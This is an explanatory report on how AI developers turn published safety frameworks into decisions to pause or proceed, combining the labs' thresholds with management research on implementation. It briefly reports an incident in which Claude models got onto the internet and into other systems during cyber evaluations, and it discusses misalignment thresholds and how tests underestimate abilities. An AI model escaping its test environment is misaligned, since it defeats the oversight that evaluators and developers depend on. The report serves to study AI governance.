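# How AI labs turn published safety frameworks into decisions to pause or proceed

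## What the safety frameworks promise and which decisions they cover

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes the abilities that would make its models dangerous and the protections it will put in place before continuing work on such models. Most leading developers have published one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks cover risks of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Wrong answers and offensive text mostly fall under other policies.

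The companies wrote these documents voluntarily. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### The if-then form

The central promise in most frameworks is that if a model can do X, then Y must be in place. X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. Y is a set of safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a model. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, limit who has access, or protect its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) from theft.

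Google DeepMind maps the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets a threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. One of OpenAI's thresholds describes a model that gives meaningful help to "novices" (people with only a basic technical background) in making a known biological or chemical threat. If a model has that ability, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected these and many similar passages in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

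The form lets a company promise expensive protections without first settling when, or whether, it will need them. It leaves open what happens if X arrives before Y is ready. Anthropic's first policy addressed that case. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause, or temporarily halt, development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions were less clear. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, said that if the company needed stronger safeguards and could not supply them immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That wording does not specify whether a training run would stop immediately.

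### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind adopted a similar one within months of Anthropic's first version, according to Anthropic's (2026) account of why it later rewrote its policy. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

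### The frameworks in force in late 2026

OpenAI works under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release and security controls during development. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development, whatever the release plans. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee, approves the threat models behind these thresholds. One commentator, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the text rarely states how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

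OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version had appeared by early December. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it named Astra its first Critical model, for cybersecurity. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which explains how its practices align with new legal requirements. When it introduced that framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

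The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, was an internal team method that finds ways around the safeguards as well as participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records its completion in October.

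Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has required Anthropic to delay work in only two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, defined as one past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a report under this policy, not a newer version of it. In early November, UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report that the company was considering revising the policy again.

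Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.0 of its framework, the one in METR's comparison, has levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies the CCLs again and also includes assessments against a further set of levels, abbreviated TCL, so Google has probably revised the framework since version 3.0.

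All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for changing the framework itself. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati group G42. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver have conditions only for deployment, NVIDIA and the start-up Magic have them only for development, and Cohere has neither. Meta's wording is among the plainest. It says the company will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which predates the narrower conditions now in force.

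### The decisions in a model's life

A stop-or-go decision is any decision to start, continue, pause, delay, restrict or release work on a model. Labs make these decisions at six or more points, and there was an example of each in 2026.

The earliest decision is whether to start pre-training, the long and costly computation that produces the basic model. In November Anthropic put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, to January. After pre-training comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI paused about two weeks of RL in August and put its largest planned run on hold. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often begins well before any customer sees the model. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though its chief executive,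 Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Labs also decide when to give outside testers a model, whose safeguards may not yet be complete. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models got onto the internet and into other systems during evaluations, then resumed them by 31 August. Labs can also limit who gets a model at release. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public at its launch on 30 September. Access can also be withdrawn after release. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* reports that the US government briefly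 forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models after their release in June.

The written rules cover these decisions unevenly.

| Decision | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large run | No separate trigger; Critical safeguards apply once a model in development reaches that level | Delay in the two rival scenarios | Conditions for halting development |
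| Continue RL training | Safeguards during development at Critical | Delay in the two rival scenarios | Conditions for halting development |
| Deploy internally | Security controls at High, safeguards at Critical | Delay in the two rival scenarios; published analysis if risk rises significantly | Levels for machine learning research and misalignment bear on it |
| Let outsiders test | Outside the halting conditions | Outside review of some Risk Reports; no trigger for pausing tests | Outside the halting conditions |
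| Release to the public | Safeguards first, from High upwards | Delay in the two rival scenarios; published analysis for significantly more capable models | Conditions for halting deployment |
| Withdraw a model | Unclear; the High rule concerns the time before release | Each Risk Report must justify the risks of deployed models | Unclear; the conditions concern deployment plans |

Anthropic's rule on internal deployment mainly requires disclosure. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Staff may have used the model for weeks by then. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, so its practice goes further than the policy's text. The critic Nathan Calvin, as summarised in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains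 that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Few of the 2026 decisions followed from a written trigger. OpenAI's August pause comes closest. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it paused Astra work after that finding. Anthropic's testing pause followed an incident, and the withdrawal followed government pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's November measures as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

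### Absolute and marginal risk

Two labs can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to release it if one measures absolute risk and the other measures marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses with its safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other developers' models already pose.

In an example with invented figures, releasing a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen might raise the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000 if no other model had this ability. If a rival had already released an equally able model with weaker safeguards, most attackers would use the rival's, and releasing the second model might add only 1 in 10,000. The absolute risk is the same in both cases, but the marginal risk is 90% lower in the second.

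The thresholds mostly use fixed baselines, so a rival's release does not make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind measures weapons assistance compared with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023.

Marginal risk matters once a company has crossed a threshold and must decide what to do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", a passage quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective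 level. Anthropic also allows itself a marginal-risk argument, provided it publishes how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic justifies this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is serious, but every lab can use it at the same time. Five labs with similar models could each conclude that it adds little risk while the total risk stays high. OpenAI's check on overall risk partly guards against this. Anthropic's argument also depends on knowing about rivals' unreleased work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

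### From a public sentence to an instruction

Even a simple rule can be hard to apply in practice. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy clarified an ambiguous definition of the interval and extended the interval to six months.

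The automated-research threshold is a much harder case. Anthropic considers it met if, for example, the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they bring an 81-fold gain in a doubled year. Anthropic has revised the wording twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

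That difficulty became public in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it told US securities regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

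The policy would have given little guidance to an engineer with a training job to launch on 11 November. Crossing this threshold stops a run only if one of the two rival scenarios also holds, and the text does not specify who would tell the engineer that one does, which jobs a delay would cover, or what would allow them to restart. Someone inside the company has to decide these things before the policy can change what a team does that day, and those decisions may differ from what the public thought the policy promised.

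## What research says about carrying a strategy into daily decisions

Most large organisations share that engineer's problem. Senior people write down an aim, and people several levels below them have to work out what it means for their own work. Strategy translation is the process by which managers and teams turn a general aim into specific choices, often changing the aim along the way. Management scholars and political scientists have studied it since about 1970, mainly in manufacturers, utilities and public agencies. The early research was not about AI developers, so it is most useful as a source of predictions to test against the labs' record.

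### Intended and realised strategy

Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. By that definition, an organisation can have a strategy that nobody wrote down, and it can also have a written strategy that it never follows. Mintzberg and colleagues reconstructed decades of decisions at organisations including a supermarket chain, Volkswagen and the US government during the Vietnam War. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) compared what leaders intend with what their organisations do. They called a strategy deliberate if people carried out what the leaders intended, and emergent if a pattern formed without that intention or despite it.

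A strategy is perfectly deliberate only if leaders have precise intentions, almost everyone in the organisation shares them, and no outside force, such as a market or a government, interferes. Mintzberg and Waters doubted that any organisation fully meets all three conditions, so they described eight types of real strategy along a continuum. With a "planned" strategy, leaders state exact intentions and use budgets and controls to make sure they are carried out. With an "umbrella" strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others act within them. With an "imposed" strategy, someone outside dictates the organisation's pattern of actions.

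An if-then rule resembles a planned strategy. Anthropic's present policy, under which the company would "strongly consider" pausing in most cases, is closer to an umbrella strategy. The US government imposed the June suspension of Mythos and Fable. If a framework works as a plan, stops would follow its thresholds and its wording would change little between stops. Under an umbrella strategy, stops would follow incidents, competitors' moves and executives' judgement, and the company would later rewrite the text to match what it had already done. Most of the 2026 decisions look more like an umbrella strategy, though the sample is only a handful of decisions at three companies.

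### The managers who allocate resources

For *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School followed several investment projects through one large, diversified company. He found that specialists near the bottom defined each project, and a division manager then decided whether to risk their own reputation by backing it. Executives rarely rejected a proposal that had come that far, contrary to the usual picture of them comparing proposals and picking the best. They influenced the outcome mostly in advance, by setting the measures and rewards that led managers to sponsor some projects and drop others.

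Robert Burgelman (1983) extended this work in a study of six new ventures inside a diversified firm. Middle managers found money and people for ventures that the official strategy did not cover, and senior executives then changed the strategy to include the ones that succeeded. Burgelman later described a clear example at the chipmaker Intel. In the early 1980s Intel's leaders still regarded memory chips as the core of the business, but under an existing rule, production planners gave factory capacity to the products that earned the most per silicon wafer, which were increasingly microprocessors. By the time executives decided to leave the main memory market in 1985, the planners had already moved most of the capacity away from it.

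At an AI lab, computing power and the time of people who can build safeguards are scarce. The managers who allocate them make many small choices before any committee meets. If Bower's finding carries over, review committees should turn down very little, and a long run of approvals would not show whether the committee is weak or the proposals are safe. Earlier decisions would be better evidence, such as how much computing power and how many staff a lab gave to safeguards in the months before a model reached a threshold.

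Steven Floyd and Bill Wooldridge (1992) surveyed 259 middle managers in 25 organisations about their part in strategy and described four roles. Middle managers carry out the plan, which is the role most policies assume. They also protect experiments outside the plan, champion new ideas to their superiors, and synthesise information by selecting and interpreting the facts their superiors see. The managers reported their own influence, so they may have exaggerated it.

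Synthesis probably matters most for a capability threshold. Executives read a summary rather than thousands of test transcripts, and its writer has to describe mixed results in a few sentences. When a threshold is vague, the summary is likely to largely determine the decision, and equally competent writers will probably sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

### How staff interpret a change

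*From Intended Strategies to Unintended Outcomes* (2005), by Julia Balogun and Gerry Johnson, follows middle managers at a newly privatised British utility as it split a single hierarchy into separate divisions. The evidence came partly from diaries the managers kept. Senior managers designed and announced the new structure, but middle managers learned what it meant largely from one another, through stories, gossip, jokes and the way colleagues behaved. The divisions now had to deal with each other through contracts, and tension grew between them that senior managers had not intended.

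This was one company going through one change, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does suggest that staff learn what a policy means from how it is applied. People in a lab will probably learn more from the first real pause than they did from the framework. If managers restart the work after a few days without explaining what has changed, or if the person who raised the alarm loses standing, colleagues will probably take the next stop order less seriously, whatever the framework's wording.

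Policies also change as they move between organisations. In *Travels of Ideas* (1996), the organisation theorist Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges describe how ideas change as they spread, a process they call "translation", a term borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour. In their account, someone first turns an idea into an object, such as a text or a diagram. The object travels, and people elsewhere turn it back into action that fits their own circumstances. The essay offers a way to describe this change but does not measure it.

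Safety frameworks have spread in much this way, from METR's original concept to the twelve companies' own versions. If Czarniawska is right, companies with similar wording should make quite different decisions about whether to pause or proceed, because each fitted the wording to a different business. The six companies that have conditions for halting both development and deployment are a good test of this. If they stop at similar points for similar reasons, the written form matters more than her account suggests.

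### Promises between departments

Donald Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull asked managers why strategies fail and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* as *Why Strategy Execution Unravels* (2015). According to Graphite's *Why Strategy Execution Fails*, the research included more than 40 experiments and a survey of nearly 8,000 managers in more than 250 companies.

The survey measured execution by asking managers how often they could count on other people to keep their promises. Of the managers, 84% could rely on their boss and their direct reports all or most of the time (reprinted in Low, 2015). Only 9% could rely on colleagues in other functions and units all the time, and about half could most of the time. Managers rated colleagues in other units about as reliable as outside suppliers and distributors (Government Executive, 2015). Those who could not rely on other units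 duplicated work, let promises to customers slip, delayed their own deliverables or passed up opportunities. They also thought their companies handled the resulting conflicts badly two times out of three.

When the researchers asked managers to name the single greatest obstacle to execution, 30% chose failure to coordinate across units. OnStrategy's *Three surprising myths to why strategy execution fails* puts poor alignment at 40%, so coordination was not the most common complaint. The researchers still thought coordination was the more neglected problem, because most of the companies already had good systems for passing goals down the hierarchy. All these figures are managers' opinions of their colleagues, and those colleagues might have rated the managers just as poorly.

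A safety framework requires a lot of coordination between teams. One team tests the model, another protects the weights, another schedules computing power, and a product team has a launch date. The process can fail even if each team does its part properly. Breakdowns should therefore result more often from late or missing handovers between teams than from engineers refusing instructions. Researchers could check this against incident reports if companies published enough detail about who knew what, and when.

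### Rules that people ignore and rules that miss their purpose

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the result the policy was meant to produce. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a theoretical paper. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and that a company with the expected department or plan looks competent and gets support more easily. If the structure doesn't suit the daily work, the organisation keeps both and avoids looking closely at how they fit together. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal programme to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

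Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the later research and distinguished policy-practice decoupling, where people do not follow the rule, from means-ends decoupling, where they follow it but it does not achieve its purpose. As Ali and colleagues summarise the argument, demands for transparency have led outsiders to see ignoring a policy as a moral failure, so organisations increasingly do what they promised. Means-ends decoupling then becomes the more common problem, especially where results are hard to measure.

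A lab that skipped a test it had promised would show policy-practice decoupling, while a lab that ran every test on time, but with tests that could not detect the dangerous ability, would show means-ends decoupling. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, a small gap between policy and practice with little obvious bearing on risk. Outsiders can check a date much more easily than they can check whether an evaluation would have caught a dangerous model.

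The results of a safety framework are unusually hard to measure, because success means that a catastrophe did not happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in its November update that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. More precise wording may not solve this. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about "red lines", limits that should set off a large response from developers or governments. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score is easy to verify, but it can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

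If Bromley and Powell are right, labs should miss fewer deadlines and skip fewer tests as laws and outside reviewers press them to keep their word, but evidence that the completed work lowers risk should not improve as quickly. A lab could disprove this by showing that its safeguards had stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Research on corporate social responsibility faces the same problem, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking what the programmes change.

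A gap between policy and practice can arise without bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under the same pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did so deliberately, typically when outsiders knew much less than they did. In other cases, the gap emerged from uncoordinated local decisions, when outsiders wanted conflicting things and managers disagreed about how to respond.

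Deliberate gaps between a lab's safety framework and its practice would be easiest to keep up in internal deployment, because outsiders see very little of it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing is so expensive that developers have strong reasons to comply only superficially, and that they need internal audit teams to check whether they follow their own commitments.

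### The chain of approvals

A decision to pause can also fail when nobody opposes it. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works and business loans in Oakland, California, to create some 3,000 jobs. Three years later most of the money was unspent and few of the jobs existed, although almost everyone involved had supported the programme. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky traced the failure to the number of agreements the programme required, counting 70 across 30 decision points. Even if each agreement had an independent 99% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be only about 49% (0.99 to the 70th power).

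A pause in a training run has a shorter chain. Suppose that six things have to go right:

1. A test detects the dangerous ability.
2. Evaluators judge that the result crosses the threshold.
3. Their report reaches the people who can order a stop.
4. Those people order one.
5. The order names the right jobs.
6. Engineers stop those jobs and do not restart them.

If a pause depends on six independent steps, and each goes right nine times in ten, the pause happens about 53% of the time (0.9^6). A lab with competent people at every step would still miss almost half the pauses its policy requires.

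Elinor Bowen (1982) objected that real steps are not independent and that people can try again after a failure. Early support can attract more support, and a skilled manager can combine several approvals into one meeting. The figures below, which use invented probabilities, show how much each assumption matters.

| Assumption | Chance that the pause happens |
|---|---|
| Six independent steps at 90%, one attempt each | 53% |
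| The first step at 90%, then 99% for each later step because support builds | 86% |
| Six steps packaged into two joint decisions at 90% each | 81% |
| Six independent steps at 90%, with one retry after any failure | 94% |

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further, concluding that Pressman and Wildavsky's proof depends on its assumptions and that their probabilities have no empirical basis. The 90% figure used here has no empirical basis either. Nobody outside the labs knows how reliable any of the six steps is, and the reliability of the first, detection, probably varies a great deal between kinds of risk.

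Retrying works less well for a pause than for a jobs programme, because the training run continues in the meantime. Suppose each attempt at a step takes one day. The lab then has a 53% chance of stopping the run within six days, 85% within seven and 96% within eight. Two extra days may be harmless, but if each attempt needs a weekly meeting, the same steps take six to eight weeks, and the run may finish first.

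The chain can also favour caution. When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, safeguards must be ready before release, so a missing approval keeps the model unreleased, whereas a training run already under way continues unless someone approves stopping it. Delayed releases should therefore be more common and more dependable than interrupted training runs, even at companies that promise both. A lab could narrow the difference by making its runs expire unless someone renews them. Research on stop rules and on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, addresses the related problem that people who could stop a project often do not want to.

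### Responsible-AI staff in technology firms

The closest evidence about AI comes from interviews with people who work on what technology companies usually call responsible AI, which means making AI products fairer, safer or easier to explain. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners about which organisational structures help or hinder this work. Ali and colleagues later contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most were current or former responsible-AI staff, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Many of the others contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

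Product teams were mostly agreeable to the interviewees but did not act on their concerns, because the interviewees lacked the authority to require changes. Ali and colleagues identified three barriers. Launch dates came first, so a concern that would delay a product often went unaddressed. Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, and fairness was hard to express as a number. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

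As a result, people who wanted to slow a product down had to rely on persuasion and take the risk themselves. One interviewee called being loud about "putting more brakes on" a product "a risky thing to do". Another left a company after realising that they would probably be the one to discover a serious problem near a launch and would have no protection for reporting it. A third very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

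A safety framework could remove some of these obstacles. When responsible-AI staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?", and often there was no answer. A framework at least specifies a threshold, and it can give a committee or an officer a formal role, but it does not change the launch date. Interviewees reported good experiences when product teams consulted them during early design, and scrambles when teams came to them after training a model. If labs resemble these companies, safety findings should change plans more often when they arrive early in a model's development than in the last weeks before release.

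*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 found that the available policies, processes and tools were too abstract for real development work. In one survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, companies struggled to apply published guidelines largely because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development.

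The review also found progress. Before 2023, researchers mostly described individual advocates who improvised. Later studies more often described dedicated staff, required checklists and internal audits. A few companies had also begun to count good documentation in staff performance targets. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding time for the work.

These counts do not measure how often companies neglect the work. The studies overlap in their subjects, and people who agree to discuss the obstacles in their jobs are likely to report obstacles. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only three reported observing people at work (contextual inquiry), and two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees and documents that leave its decisions unchanged. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on US anti-discrimination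 law, which found that courts accepted the procedures companies built as evidence of good conduct even when little else had changed.

A smaller study, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), came closer to daily practice by following one technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had planned to improve templates and checklists, but found that the larger problem was practitioners who felt disconnected from the process or resisted it, so better forms would have achieved little. The evidence comes from a single organisation, though the researchers had heard similar accounts elsewhere.

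Product managers are especially important because they control the schedule and often the budget. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes their role in putting ethical principles into practice as critical and understudied. In the companies Ali and colleagues examined, a team that needed new data or a fairness evaluation had to get the time and money from a product manager, much as Bower's specialists needed a division manager to sponsor their projects.

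### Inside the frontier labs

No published study appears to have observed staff inside a frontier lab as they turned a safety framework's thresholds into tests, meetings and then instructions. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and suggest that these companies' speed and high stakes may produce different patterns from those in established technology firms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation. They did not observe a company making a decision. Other research, such as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), relies on the published documents.

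Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews in August and September 2025. Twenty-five accepted, including seven then at frontier companies and four who had left them. All the participants at frontier companies described regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, and said it was encouraged. One was impressed that leaders raised concerns about such systems unprompted. In the responsible-AI interviews, by contrast, staff complained most about too little support from leadership.

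People who talk about a risk won't necessarily stop work because of it. The same researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One at a frontier company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another worried that developers who set a threshold early might reach it and halt useful work, only to find that little had changed. Staff who expect a threshold to look foolish in hindsight are likely to interpret it loosely when they reach it, so a lab could have trouble enforcing its own rule even if its leaders take the risk seriously.

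Outsiders learn about practice inside the labs mainly from company announcements and safety reports, outside evaluators, journalists and former employees. Those sources are much more likely to include a pause that happened than one that an employee proposed and a manager rejected. Readers can tell from a list of known pauses that a lab sometimes stops, but not how often it considered stopping and carried on.

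## Turning a written threshold into a test

Labs publish more about the first two steps of a pause, detecting a dangerous ability and judging that it crosses a threshold, than about the steps that follow. The system cards released with new models report scores on dozens of tests, but readers can rarely tell from them whether a model has crossed a threshold. Lab staff make several choices in turning a framework's written threshold into a test score, and more after they have the score.

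### From a sentence to a score

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns models that could meaningfully help novices, shows most of these choices. Turning the threshold into a test starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm and how. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt tests that follow that danger closely. It doesn't track nuclear weapons as a category, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

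In the biology threat model, a novice tries to make a known pathogen. Testing that directly would mean letting novices try, so OpenAI looks for the point where they would most likely fail. It hypothesizes that they would lack practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four written tests of that skill.

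OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. A model that reaches this score may have crossed the written threshold. OpenAI bases these scores on how experts did on the same questions. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22%, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score needed to be in the top fifth of the group.

| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
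|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had exceeded three of the four warning levels. The tacit knowledge result depends on how evaluators count refusals. Safety training makes a model decline questions it could have answered, so OpenAI counts each refusal as a success and treats the result as an upper bound. Without that rule, Astra would have exceeded only two of the levels.

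The scores also do not show that a novice with Astra's help would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI says studies of people doing real lab work may change its conclusion, and as a precaution it treats the model as High. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI mostly had no expert scores to use. It set the warning levels on its three newest tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls setting them "difficult".

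Testers also have to draw out what the model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task it can do because of a poor prompt, too little time or missing tools. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even then, OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

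If test results are a lower bound, a lab needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy required testers to use 1% of computing power for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer before the threshold. Anthropic also retested whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms, had grown fourfold. A model that only just cleared the buffer would therefore face new tests before it could reach the threshold. Anthropic dropped the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

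Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests for a similar purpose and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in some domains with version 3.1 of its framework. These are the TCLs in its report on Gemini 4 Argon.

At OpenAI, staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower evidence, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a test score alone does not stop work.

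### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because someone with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt might have succeeded. Suppose testers try a task 300 times and the model fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the testers can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

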